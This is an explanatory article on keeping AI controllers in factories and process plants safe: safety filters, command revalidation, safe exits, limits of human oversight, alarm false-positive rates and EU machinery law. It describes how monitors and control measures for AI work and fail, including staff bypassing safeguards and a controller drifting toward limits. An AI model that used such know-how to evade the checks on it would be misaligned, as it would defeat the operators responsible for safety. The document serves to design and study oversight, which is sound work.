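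How much a filter interferes with a robot's work depends on the task. *Towards Online Safety Corrections for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (2024) tested a robot arm with and without safety corrections in several layouts. Without correction, the arm always reached its target but collided in 32 per cent of runs even in the easiest layout. With correction, it never collided and reached the target in 83 to 100 per cent of runs, with the lowest rate in the layout where an obstacle blocked the workspace.

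### An envelope for a robot beside a person

The German research institute Fraunhofer IKS and the Japanese company Hitachi combined several safeguards around a controller trained by reinforcement learning. In their simulation, the controller guided a robot arm as it moved a workpiece to a target while a worker entered the workspace in different ways.

In *Architectural Mitigation of Control AI Risk Factors for Safe Human-Robot-Collaboration*, Kreutz, Beck and colleagues (2026) started from what can go wrong in an AI component and chose a protective measure for each relevant risk. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* sorts the measures into self-protecting, self-monitoring and self-checking, which together form an "AI safety envelope" around the controller.

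The team ran 10,000 test scenarios and counted how many ended safely and how many ended with the workpiece at its target. Each safety measure raised the share of safe scenarios, and all of them together raised it further than any one alone, which suggests that they catch different errors. The envelope sometimes intervened in scenarios that the controller would have completed safely by itself, but Fraunhofer IKS judged the lost productivity acceptable.

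The institute's account does not include the rates. "Safer" could mean an improvement from 90 to 95 per cent or from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent, and a plant operator would treat these very differently. The test is also a simulation with a simple task. It supports layering safeguards but does not yet show whether the layers together would reach performance level *d*.

### Checking a command at the moment it takes effect

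A command that was safe when software chose it can become unsafe before the machine carries it out. Suppose a planner based on a language model takes a second to decide to restart a conveyor, and an operator may then need to confirm the command. Meanwhile, another operator pauses the line to clear a jam. The restart command is still correctly written, but carrying it out could injure the second operator, whose hands are now in the machine.

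D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, studied where the last check on a command should take place. In their system, each command carries an expiry time and the conditions it relies on, such as "the line is running". Software rechecks these conditions just before it releases the command.

This software can miss changes because it reads a copy of the plant's state that lags behind the controller's own. The team paused an emulated line shortly after submitting each restart command. When only the copy was checked, 567 of 1,100 commands acted on a paused line. None of 1,100 did when the controller checked the line in the same cycle that it carried out the command. On OpenPLC, an open-source software PLC, about one in six unchecked commands acted on a paused line, and none of the checked ones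 did.

The researchers chose when to pause the line, so the one-half figure does not estimate how often this happens in factories. The length of the gap is more informative. On their main test network, the check missed at least half of the pauses that came 6 to 16 milliseconds after submission. Over a local wireless network, the dangerous period was 20 to 40 milliseconds. As D'Agati and colleagues acknowledge, the zeros follow from the design, since a controller that checks and acts in one cycle cannot miss its own pause.

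If an operator pauses and restarts the line while a command is waiting, a simple interlock may carry out the command because the line is running again. This happened in 285 of 1,000 trials. The operator may have changed something during the pause, so D'Agati and colleagues gave the line a counter that goes up with every change, including a pause or a restart. If the planner made its decision when the counter stood at 17, a pause and restart move it to 19. The command still carries the number 17, so the controller refuses it. With the counter, none of 1,000 commands got through.

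A poorly designed counter can also block valid commands. When the counter advanced with every update anywhere in the cell, the software refused 12 per cent of valid commands at 20 updates a second and 64 per cent at 100. When the counter advanced only with changes in the conditions the command depended on, the software refused none in the same test.

Old decisions are most likely to be wrong where work waits in a queue. In one job shop's records, fewer than 1 per cent of decisions became outdated within a minute, unless the software made them just as a machine fell idle. Within an hour, between 5 and 43 per cent did, depending on how the shop scheduled its work. These figures come from a single plant, and all the controllers in the study were software that was not connected to a physical machine. D'Agati and colleagues stress that their check does not guarantee physical safety, which remains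 the job of the safety controller.

### How a safeguard can miss the danger

A safeguard can prevent only the hazards it checks for. The tank's filter would let the AI pump acid into a tank of alkali as long as the level stayed below 5.0 metres. In the study by D'Agati and colleagues, the software checked only the conditions that a command declared, so restart commands that did not list "the line is running" as a condition went out after every pause. The team fixed this by letting the plant's operator attach compulsory conditions to each type of command, but someone still has to think of them. *OT Actuation Finality* (2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, similarly says that most harmful commands never reach the limit at which a process plant's separate safety system trips.

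Even a well-chosen measurement can fail if the safeguard and the AI share a sensor. The low reading in the tank would mislead both, so the AI would keep asking for more liquid and the filter would keep allowing it. A second sensor helps, but less so if one fault can affect both. Suppose each sensor reads dangerously low for one hour in 1,000. If their faults are independent, both are wrong for one hour in a million. If one fault in 20 affects both, perhaps because the same foam coats them, both are wrong for about one hour in 20,000, or 50 times as often. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), simple duplication leaves a system open to shared faults, and using different algorithms or types of sensor reduces them. A float and a scale under the tank would be a better pair than two floats.

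Too many interventions are also dangerous, because someone will eventually try to bypass a monitor that mostly raises false alarms. Suppose a monitor checks a controller every 10 seconds and wrongly stops the line once in 10,000 checks. At 8,640 checks a day, that is about 315 needless stops a year. If each stop lasts ten minutes, the plant loses more than 50 hours of production. If the controller makes one truly dangerous proposal in the same year, staff will have seen over 300 false alarms and only one real one.

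People sometimes work around safeguards for sensible reasons. The researchers who measured collisions with the UR10e put foam on their measuring device so that the robot's safety controller would not interrupt the experiments. That is harmless in a laboratory, but the equivalent on a production line might be a taped-down door switch. A safeguard may also not suit the task. *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), a set of simulated tasks for training robots, includes a safeguard that stops the robot before it touches a person. Its developers note that this is too restrictive for handovers, which require contact, and that a limit on speed and force fits that task better.

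Designers can reduce the temptation by using filters, which make small corrections, for most interventions and stopping the machine completely only in the last few centimetres of margin. They can also count the interventions to detect changes. If a filter changes 2 per cent of commands in March and 15 per cent in June, either the process has drifted or the controller has learned to operate closer to the limit.

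### When stopping is the dangerous thing to do

Most of the safeguards above work by stopping the machine. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats a fully stopped robot as the safe state, which makes sense for an arm near a person. But even there, a stop that cuts power to a suction gripper makes it drop its carton.

In a chemical reactor, simply stopping may be the worst choice. Suppose a reactor runs at 80°C, must not exceed 120°C, and receives a liquid that releases heat as it reacts. Each kilogram of unreacted liquid can warm the contents by 0.5°C. If the cooling fails when the reactor holds 100 kilograms of unreacted liquid, the temperature can rise by 50°C to 130°C. Closing the feed valve then would not prevent this, because the liquid is already inside.

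A safeguard that monitors only the temperature would read a normal 80°C until the cooling failed. It should instead limit the unreacted liquid to 80 kilograms, so that the temperature reaches no more than 120°C in the worst case. No sensor measures the unreacted liquid directly, so software has to calculate it from the liquid added and the heat the cooling has removed. In practice, the limit should be somewhat lower to allow for errors in this estimate. The limit is meant to ensure that the process can always be brought to a safe state, whatever the AI does next.

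The way out then depends on the stage of the process. For this reactor, engineers might approve the following exits:

| Stage when the AI loses control | Approved exit | What must keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Before feeding | Keep the feed valve closed | Nothing |
| During feeding | Close the feed valve, cool fully and stir until all the liquid has reacted | Cooling pump and stirrer |
| Cooling the finished product | A conventional controller completes the cooling | Cooling pump and stirrer |
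| Pumping the product out, if it hardens in the pipe | Finish pumping, then flush the pipe | Transfer pump |

Only the first exit is a standstill. The others need power from a source that does not fail along with the AI, and they must work without the network or database the AI depends on. Sha and colleagues included a backup controller in Simplex for such cases, where equipment does not become safe by itself when something fails.

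In *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) argues that automation teams should define and approve such exits in advance, because stopping a physical action midway can create new risks. Some plants already have parts of such exits. Valves have a fail position, which they take when they lose power or air pressure. ISA-88, a standard for batch processes, and PackML, a set of standard states for packaging machines, both define states other than "on" and "off". A PackML machine can hold, suspend or stop, and after a stop it passes through a "resetting" state in which, according to the OPC Foundation's *PackMLExecuteStateMachineType*, no hazardous motion should happen. These states give engineers a structure, but their names don't specify what each piece of equipment does, such as whether the stirrer turns during "holding".

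Gill-Lakhowal also distinguishes withdrawn permission from a fault or a hazard. If a supervisor withdraws the AI's authority during a weld, nothing is broken and nobody is in danger, so the best response may be to let a fixed program finish the weld. If a person steps through the fence, the robot has to stop at once, and the plant scraps the part.

Commands that begin an exit need different treatment from other commands. D'Agati and colleagues exempt supervisory stops from their checks, so that an outdated database can't delay them, and leave emergency stops to the safety controller. In their system, a stop also cancels earlier restart commands for the same machine. Without this rule, 238 of 330 restarts went out after the stop, and with it none did. For the reactor, someone has to decide which commands count as stops, and the list should include "close the feed valve" but not "switch off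 the stirrer".

Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing the exits by withdrawing the AI's authority at random moments and comparing the result with the approved plan. He also advises recording how long the withdrawal takes to reach the valve or motor. Random tests alone can miss short stages. If pumping takes three minutes of a six-hour batch, one random test has a 1 in 120 chance of hitting it, and the plant would need about 360 tests for a 95 per cent chance of hitting it at least once. Engineers can run that many on a simulator, but on the real reactor they should choose the moments deliberately and test every stage at least once.

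## What can operators still oversee when the system changes itself?

A supervisor can withdraw an AI's authority only after noticing a reason to. How much they can notice depends largely on how fast the machine acts and how well they still know the process.

### Approving, supervising and reviewing

A system with a human in the loop waits for a person's decision at key points, while one with a human on the loop runs more autonomously as a person watches and can take control. Pfister (2025), in *Human-Machine Collaboration and Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Cyber-Physical Systems*, uses these definitions and notes that people and machines work at different paces, which makes it hard to fit people into loops such as MAPE-K. A plant can also let the AI act alone and have someone review the log afterwards.

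Suppose an AI runs the whole detergent line. It times the filling valve, adjusts the mixing tank's temperature, and proposes a new recipe and layout whenever the plant changes product.

| Pace of the AI's decisions | Approving each action | Supervising and intervening | Reviewing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds (closing the valve) | Impossible | Only by stopping the line or switching off the AI | Statistics and samples from the log |
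| Minutes (changing the tank temperature) | Possible for a few decisions an hour | Possible if the process leaves enough time | Every shift or every day |
| Once per product change (new recipe or layout) | Feasible, with hours for checks | During the first batches | Comparison of results with the forecast |

At 30 bottles a minute, the valve closes every two seconds, too fast for anyone to judge each closing command. People can instead approve the permitted range of the cut-off and the version of the controller that works within it. They then oversee the rule for closing the valve rather than each closing, but this works only while the rule stays fixed.

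Even decisions that come only every few minutes would add up to many approvals over a shift. Operators at Yokkaichi used to adjust their valves about every 15 minutes, or 32 times in an eight-hour shift. The Darmstadt controller made a choice every three minutes, so approving each one would mean 160 approvals a shift.

Supervision works only if operators have enough time to respond. Suppose an alarm sounds when a mixing tank reaches 60°C, and the product spoils at 70°C. If the tank can warm by 1°C a minute, the operator has ten minutes. Noticing the alarm takes one minute, finding the cause five, and acting one, and the tank takes two more to respond. The total is nine minutes, so the operator can just prevent spoilage. If the AI later learns to heat the tank twice as fast, the operator has only five minutes, which is too short even though the alarm, procedure and staffing are the same. A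 plant that relies on supervision therefore has to limit how fast the AI can change process conditions, as well as how far.

Approval suits product changes best because a person has time to check the evidence. Hoang and colleagues' advisory system for machining rotor blades splits each blade's error into parts, such as tool path and estimated tool wear. An engineer who doubts the wear estimate can inspect the tool. The simulated results do not show how well people judge such proposals.

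### The jobs that automation leaves behind

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic paper on supervision, argues that designers who regard operators as unreliable automate everything they can specify and leave people the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. In most plants, people still have two of these tasks: checking that the automation works and taking over when it doesn't.

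Taking over requires skill that fades without use. According to Bainbridge, an experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. An operator who has only watched for years may be inexperienced again. Operators also tend to have to take over when something is already wrong and the task is harder than usual.

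Operators also forget knowledge they don't use. Suppose a plant has one serious upset a month and five crews, so each crew handles two or three a year. If an AI then deals with 23 out of every 24 upsets, people handle one every two years, and each crew handles one every ten years on average. That upset will probably be unusual, since the AI could not handle it.

Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge describes manual operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over quickly from an automatic system doesn't have that time to prepare.

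Monitoring has its own limits. Bainbridge cites research from 1950 showing that even highly motivated people can effectively watch a display for only about half an hour if little happens on it. Automatic alarms therefore have to do that job, which raises the question of who notices when the alarms fail. Making operators write a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is poorly placed to judge those decisions, and Bainbridge concludes that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task."

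The paper also describes how automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control, as the tuner did with the worn filling valve. It advises that automatic systems should fail obviously. For failures that develop within seconds, it recommends a reliable automatic response. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, it recommends not building the process.

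Earlier studies, many of them from aviation, support this argument, but it concerns automation that followed fixed rules. Self-adaptation probably makes the problem worse, since operators could at least learn how a fixed controller behaves. Bainbridge also warned that the automated plants of the time were relying on the skills of former manual operators. The same may be true at Yokkaichi, where the AI replaced people who had moved those valves by hand, experience their successors will not have.

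### What operators do with advice from an AI

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, tested a whole shift of workers at a Siemens electronics factory. Each worker judged whether 200 pictured products were defective, and the 9,600 judgments imply 48 workers. All of them saw a picture of a faultless product and an AI score from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless). A randomly chosen half also saw a heatmap marking where the AI had located a possible defect.

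| Result (%) | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy (average of defective products caught and good products passed) | 88.6 | 96.3 | 95.6 |
| Defective products caught | 82.0 | 93.0 | 92.9 |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5 | 98.6 | – |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4 | 96.9 | – |

Workers who saw only the score did worse than the AI alone. Those who also saw the heatmap did better than the AI alone, but by less than one percentage point. Both groups took about five seconds per product. The experiment had no group working without AI, so it cannot show how well the workers would have done by themselves.

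At five seconds each, 200 pictures take about 17 minutes. People can stay attentive for half an hour, so results might be worse over a full shift.

Heatmaps helped less with a harder task, reading chest X-rays. In an experiment by the same team, 113 radiologists each assessed 50 X-rays, and heatmaps raised balanced accuracy from 79.1 to 83.8 per cent. But radiologists with heatmaps overruled only 50.8 per cent of the wrong AI predictions, compared with 57.7 per cent for those without. A likely reason is that anyone can compare a circuit board with a picture of a good one, but radiologists have no such reference for a shadow on a lung.

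Process control is closer to what a learned controller does. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) had 92 people, mostly chemical-engineering students, operate a simulated formaldehyde plant, and analysed the results of 87. One group had ordinary alarms, the second had alarms sorted by importance, the third had sorted alarms and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had both of these plus an AI that detected the fault early, explained the consequences and listed the steps to recover. Each person dealt with three faults.

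In the two simpler faults, both in a storage tank, the AI group reacted and recovered faster than the group with on-screen procedures, and performed better overall. In the hardest fault, participants faced a flood of alarms and had to spend 18 minutes keeping a reactor from overheating, until a colleague in the field repaired its cooling. The only clear effect of the AI there was that people acknowledged more alarms. The AI did not significantly reduce the error rate in any of the three faults, though with 21 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

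Sorting the alarms significantly reduced errors during the hardest fault. A plant that wants better supervision might therefore start by sorting its alarms, which is cheaper than adding an AI. The study tested whether advice helps people deal with faults in the plant, but not whether they notice when the advice is wrong. Its participants were also students of about 25, who are not very representative of operators with twenty years of experience.

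AI might also take over some of the rare, hard cases. In *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026), agents based on language models responded to faults in a simulated acetone plant, which operators normally do. Without intervention, the plant stopped in 18 of 20 fault scenarios. With three of the four language models and a check on each proposed action, it stopped in five to eight. With the smallest model, the plant stopped 13 times without a check, 7 times when fixed rules checked the proposals, and 15 times when another language model did.

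The researchers compared the agents with taking no action, so the results do not show whether the agents are better than a trained crew. They also found four scenarios, all losses of condenser cooling, that no single action they evaluated could have rescued. If plants adopt such agents, people will be left to handle cases like these, which would strengthen Bainbridge's point.

### Twenty-one false alarms for every real one

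Supervisors of a self-adaptive line depend on monitors to alert them when the line needs checking. CISA and its partners advise plants to compare how often a monitor raises false alarms with how often real faults occur, because when faults are rare, a monitor that seems accurate can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm.

Suppose a fault is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks. The monitor catches 95 per cent of faults and raises a false alarm in 2 per cent of healthy checks. In 100,000 checks, it would on average catch 95 of the 100 faults and raise 1,998 false alarms.

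| | Checks | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Fault present | 100 | 95 |
| No fault | 99,900 | 1,998 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,093 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms, or about 4.5 per cent, are real, so an operator who learns to dismiss them will be right about 21 times out of 22. If the monitor runs a check every five minutes, the operator gets about six alarms a day and a real one roughly every four days.

Even if the monitor caught every fault, the share of alarms that are real would rise only to 4.8 per cent. Cutting false alarms from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent raises that share to 32 per cent. The system could also raise an alarm only when two equally good monitors both detect a fault. If their errors are independent, 69 per cent of the alarms are real, but the pair misses almost 10 per cent of faults instead of 5. The gain is much smaller if both monitors use the same sensor.

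The share of alarms that are correct also depends on when the monitor runs. If faults are present in 1 of every 20 checks just after the plant releases a new version of the controller, 71 per cent of the same monitor's alarms are correct. It therefore makes sense to ask operators for close attention in the hours after a change and to filter alarms more strictly the rest of the time.

### The guidance of December 2025

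On 3 December 2025, CISA, Australia's cyber security agency and their partners published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology. They wrote it for infrastructure companies, but most of it would suit a factory just as well. Its four principles are to understand AI, decide whether it suits the plant, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

Oversight starts before the purchase, and CISA advises owners to check first whether an established technology would do the job. If they choose AI, CISA advises them to limit, but not necessarily rule out, its active control of equipment without a human in the loop, for safety and because AI may respond too slowly for some processes.

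The agencies distinguish between AI that makes recommendations and AI that acts. Recommendations can go through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. AI that directly influences control needs more caution, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI updates the control logic itself, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes of state to decide when a person steps in. On the detergent line, for example, the AI might move the cut-off by itself but have to wait for a person when the value gets close to 485 millilitres, when a separate scale disagrees with the flow meter, or when the line switches from production to cleaning.

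Plants should also log the inputs and outputs of every AI component, with timestamps, and record the AI under a separate identity from people and ordinary machines. If an AI closed a valve using an operator's account, an investigator reading the log would think the operator had closed it.

The agencies recommend mechanisms that return any AI-run process to conventional automation or manual control. The plant should decide in advance how poor the AI's results may get before this happens, keep a backup of a known good state, and include the steps for bypassing the AI in its safety procedures and cyber incident plan.

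Manual control is a fallback only if someone still has the skills for it. CISA names skill erosion as a risk and advises training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, including temperature and vibration sensors and their own senses. For example, a worker can check a bearing housing for heat by holding a hand near it, and a faulty model cannot affect that check.

The agencies write, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety," but they give no figure for how much time a person must have to intervene. A plant could therefore claim to have a human in the loop because a screen has an "accept" button. The agencies recommend refining models continuously with new data and testing them in simulation first, but say little about how frequent updates affect the people who have to predict what the model will do. They also leave open whether current tools for explaining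 AI decisions are good enough for operational technology.

It is also unclear who can switch the AI off. The agencies advise buyers to agree with vendors on when AI features can be disabled, "with control given to the operator". In this guidance, "operator" usually means the company that runs the infrastructure, so a plant would still have to decide whether the person at the control panel may disable them.

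### When approval becomes a formality

There is a good case for human approval, because people know things that no sensor records, such as that the cleaners left a hose in the tank. In the Siemens factory, workers overruled most of the AI's wrong predictions. Approving proposals also keeps operators in touch with the process, which letting the system act alone does not.

The argument against relying on operators to review the system's suggestions is that people tend to agree with whatever is on the screen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions from an AI. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort and when they had a more favourable view of AI. Experience helps only partly. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with lay participants on judgments about teaching. When the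 AI suggested a wrong label without an explanation, the tutors answered wrongly 66 per cent of the time and the lay participants 75.5 per cent.

Explanations can make this worse if people take them as a reason to agree. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, right or wrong. The Siemens heatmaps did better, probably because they showed workers where to look on the product so they could check for themselves whether something was missing.

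Operators who review an AI's proposals also reject some good ones. If an AI makes 10,000 proposals and 100 are wrong, operators who perform like the Siemens workers who saw only a score would stop 86 of the bad ones and reject about 640 good ones. If the AI improves until only 10 are wrong, they would stop 8 or 9 bad ones and still reject about 650 good ones, or 75 for every bad one stopped. With heatmaps, they would reject about 14 good ones for every bad one stopped. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Rejecting a better steam setting wastes a little energy, while accepting a bad one might ruin a batch.

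As operators got used to the AI being right, they would probably reject fewer good proposals but also miss more bad ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. A plant that counts only approvals can't distinguish a very good AI from an operator who has stopped reading the proposals, since both can produce an approval rate of 99.8 per cent.

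For approval to be more than a formality, rejecting a proposal should take no more effort than accepting it. Having the operator form a view before seeing the AI's answer may also help. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), a study outside industry, found that showing people the AI's two most likely answers helped them when the AI was right but gave no meaningful gain when it was wrong. This imbalance did not appear when people instead answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the AI's answer. On the detergent line, an operator could first enter whether the product looks thicker than usual and then see the proposed cut-off.

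The plant can test its reviewers in simulator sessions that include a known share of bad proposals. Planting bad proposals in live production is a bad idea, since Bainbridge warned that operators lose trust in a computer whose failures have been artificially increased.

Human approval is useful when there are few decisions and the reviewer has time to assess them and evidence that does not come from the AI. A product change can meet these conditions, but a valve that moves every few minutes usually can't. For the valve, limits checked in advance and an operator who can switch the AI off offer more protection than 160 approval clicks a shift. The clicks may satisfy a legal duty of human oversight, but a risk assessment should not count them as protection until the plant has measured how many bad proposals they stop.

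### What operators need, and what workers ask for

Operators first need to know that the system has changed and how it now behaves. For example, a message might tell them that the controller now starts closing the steam valve 40 seconds earlier when the feed turns cold, which is more useful than a new version number. Engineers can get this information from the comparison of old and new versions that they run after an update. A model that learns online changes without separate updates, so the plant could repeat the comparison every week and notify operators when any response has shifted by more than an agreed amount.

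A system's reasons for a change help most when an operator can check them. If the system displays "Steam reduced because the tray temperature is 2°C above target", the operator can compare that temperature with a second thermometer, whereas a confidence score of 93 per cent gives them nothing to compare.

Practising manual control reduces the savings from automation, but often by less than managers fear. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift. If an AI uses 40 per cent less steam than people do, as at Yokkaichi, one hour of manual control in every eight would cut the saving to 35 per cent. If manual control is too risky, operators need a simulator, which should teach general ways of diagnosing trouble because nobody can simulate unforeseen faults. The most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, since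 it gives people the least practice.

Operators need to be able to use their authority to stop the AI, even at night. The ENEOS operators had that authority but still phoned to ask first. Bainbridge knew of a plant with the opposite problem, where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. A sensible rule would let any operator switch off the AI without asking and explain afterwards. A cluster of switch-offs would then give engineers a reason to examine the controller.

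Workers' representatives have focused their published demands more on software that manages people than on software that runs machines. In April 2024 the Trades Union Congress, the federation of most British unions, published a draft AI bill. It would require employers to assess the risks of AI that makes important decisions about workers, and to consult the workforce before using it. Workers would also have a right to an explanation and to human review. A union could ask for similar protections when a controller learns to run a line faster, since that changes the work of everyone on the line.

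Holmes (2026), in *AI manufacturing must start with workers*, a Newsweek opinion article, offers a view closer to that of the shop floor, though he does not write for a union. He wants operators, maintenance managers and team leads to help shape an AI project before the company decides what to buy. He also wants systems to show their sources and let workers question an answer without pressure to accept it. By contrast, CISA and its partners thank an oil company, technology and security firms, and Australian infrastructure organisations for contributing to their guidance, but no union.

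Workers also have reason to care about what the plant records about them. A plant can check whether supervision works by monitoring the supervisors, and Pfister notes that systems built for close teamwork may collect data on a person's fatigue or heart rate. Amazu and colleagues looked for a less intrusive method and used records that a control system already keeps, such as how quickly someone reacts, how many alarms they silence and which screens they open. These records could also show managers which workers are slow. Pfister points to Amazon, which monitored warehouse workers to assess their performance. A plant that wants honest data on how well people can oversee its AI could agree with its workforce to use such records to improve alarms and screens, but not in appraisals.

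## Who is responsible in law for a machine that changes after it is sold?

Under the December 2025 guidance, humans are responsible for functional safety, but an inspector or a court needs to know which company is responsible. EU machinery law starts with the manufacturer, the company that makes a machine, or has it made, and sells it under its own name. This works well when the machine leaves the factory finished. But a self-adaptive line may get its modules from several manufacturers, its layout from an integrator (a company that joins machines into a working system), its control model from a software supplier and its latest training data from the plant that runs it.

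The EU's Machinery Directive of 2006 still applies, but *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace it on 20 January 2027. Machines lawfully on the market by then can stay there.

### What a manufacturer has to foresee

Before selling a machine, the manufacturer must assess its risks, meet the Regulation's essential health and safety requirements, and carry out a conformity assessment to show that the machine meets them. The manufacturer then declares conformity, attaches the CE mark and keeps the technical file for at least ten years. A company that builds a machine for its own use has the same duties. If Neuromeka ran its fenceless soldering robot on a production line in the EU, it would count as the manufacturer even though it had never sold the robot.

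The risk assessment must now include hazards from intended changes in the machine's behaviour that are foreseeable at the time of sale. For the detergent cell, that means assessing every cut-off from 485 to 498 millilitres and anything else the tuner can change, such as line speed. The assessment must also cover software updates the manufacturer already plans, and interactions between machines that work as a single whole.

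Other requirements limit the learning itself. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. A self-evolving machine must keep to its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. A tuner with no upper limit on its settings would be hard to defend under these rules, because its manufacturer could not show that every value it might reach is safe.

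Self-evolving machines must also keep data on the decisions of their safety software for one year, and logs of the safety software versions loaded after sale must cover five years. The rule requires these records only to let authorities check conformity, so it gives an injured worker no right to see them.

### When someone else becomes the manufacturer

A later change can pass the manufacturer's duties to whoever makes it. The Regulation calls this a substantial modification, and the change has to meet four conditions:

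- Someone makes it, physically or digitally, after the machine is on the market or in service.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- It requires new guards or protective devices that make it necessary to modify the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

The fourth condition can produce odd results, because the same hazard can have different legal consequences depending on the remedy it requires. Suppose nobody had planned for the deeper labelling unit that left a gap on the detergent line 60 millimetres too narrow, so that the moving table could crush someone. If the plant has to add a gate that stops the table and wire it into the safety controller, it has made a substantial modification and becomes the manufacturer of the affected equipment. It does not become the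 manufacturer if a fixed panel is enough, because the safety controls stay the same, or if it can simply move the table's stopping point back by 60 millimetres.

This makes some sense. The law requires a new assessment only for changes that the original safety design cannot handle, and moving the table is also the best remedy because it removes the hazard instead of guarding against it. But a plant operator who wants to avoid the paperwork has a reason to persuade themselves that no new guard is necessary.

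A change in speed can have the same effect as adding a new part. For example, the learned tuner made the detergent line jam more often, which raised the required safety level of the door function. If the plant bought the tuner separately and now needs a second door switch and new safety logic, the plant has probably made a substantial modification. If the tuner came with the machine, the manufacturer should have foreseen the jams.

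The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) expects the new definitions to require anyone who modifies machinery to assess the risk. This is almost unavoidable, because nobody can tell whether a change meets the conditions without assessing it. A plant can assess a new gripper, but not thousands of small parameter changes a day. Online learning is therefore practical only if somebody has assessed the whole range of permitted changes in advance.

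That gives manufacturers a choice, which *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) describes for a similar rule in the AI Act. The paper is from CERRE, a think tank whose series on the subject had support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft. According to the paper, who has to reassess later changes depends on how broad the first assessment was. A manufacturer that plans for a wide range of behaviour keeps the responsibility and has more to prove before the sale, while one that plans for a narrow range leaves more of the reassessment to its customers.

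If a change raises the risk without requiring a new guard, the machine does not need a new conformity assessment, but the employer is still responsible for its safety. The EU's 2009 directive on work equipment requires employers to keep equipment safe throughout its working life and to have competent people inspect it after modifications that could make it unsafe.

Compensation follows separate rules. The EU's new product liability directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A court deciding whether a product was defective must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after sale. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then sells it or puts it into service, can be liable as its manufacturer.

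### Two readings of "self-evolving"

Most manufacturers can assess their own machines, but a notified body must assess safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and systems of this kind built into a machine. Notified bodies are independent organisations that EU countries have designated to carry out assessments. If the system is built in, the notified body assesses only that system.

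Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, points out that the Regulation gives no technical definition of "self-evolving". On the narrow reading, the term covers only models that keep learning in service. A person-detector that no longer learns does not evolve in the ordinary sense of the word. If the term covered every machine-learned model, "self-evolving behaviour" would add nothing to "machine learning approaches".

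On the broad reading, any machine-learned model that performs a safety function counts. The recitals, the introductory paragraphs that give the European Union's reasons, offer support for both readings. One exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". This fits the narrow reading because a frozen model no longer learns, but it also fits the broad one because engineers trained the model rather than programmed it. Another recital justifies independent assessment on the grounds that these systems are data-dependent, opaque, autonomous and connected. A frozen neural network depends on its training data and is as hard to inspect as one that is still learning.

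The narrow reading is closer to the wording, although the reasons for the rule favour the broad one. Intertek has advised manufacturers that machines with safety-related machine learning need assessment by a notified body. Intertek sells assessments and so benefits from this advice, but following it is also the cautious choice for a manufacturer that wants to avoid a recall. Automatic overnight retraining is harder to classify, because the machine's behaviour changes from day to day with no engineer involved, which looks a lot like "partially self-evolving".

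For a frozen detector that stops a robot when someone comes close, the choice of reading matters most if the robot's manufacturer builds the detector itself:

| How the frozen detector reaches the market | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sold separately as a safety component | Notified body, unless the manufacturer fully applies harmonised standards covering all relevant requirements | Notified body |
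| Built into the robot by the robot's manufacturer | Manufacturer's own assessment, unless the robot falls into another listed category | Notified body, for the detector only |

Harmonised standards are European standards that manufacturers can follow to show that they meet the law. The exception in the first row is of little use so far because standards for AI in safety functions are unfinished. The draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirm that products in this category may need a notified body if their digital elements fall outside the harmonised standards. For now, a separately sold detector therefore needs a notified body on either reading.

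The Commission is preparing a guide that might settle the question, but it will not be binding, so a court could still decide otherwise. According to *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a news page from IBF Solutions, which sells CE-marking software, the expert group endorsed four chapters on 5 November 2026, including one on cybersecurity. It did not endorse the chapter on AI in safety functions, because that chapter's editors had not fully agreed on the draft.

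### What moved out of the AI Act

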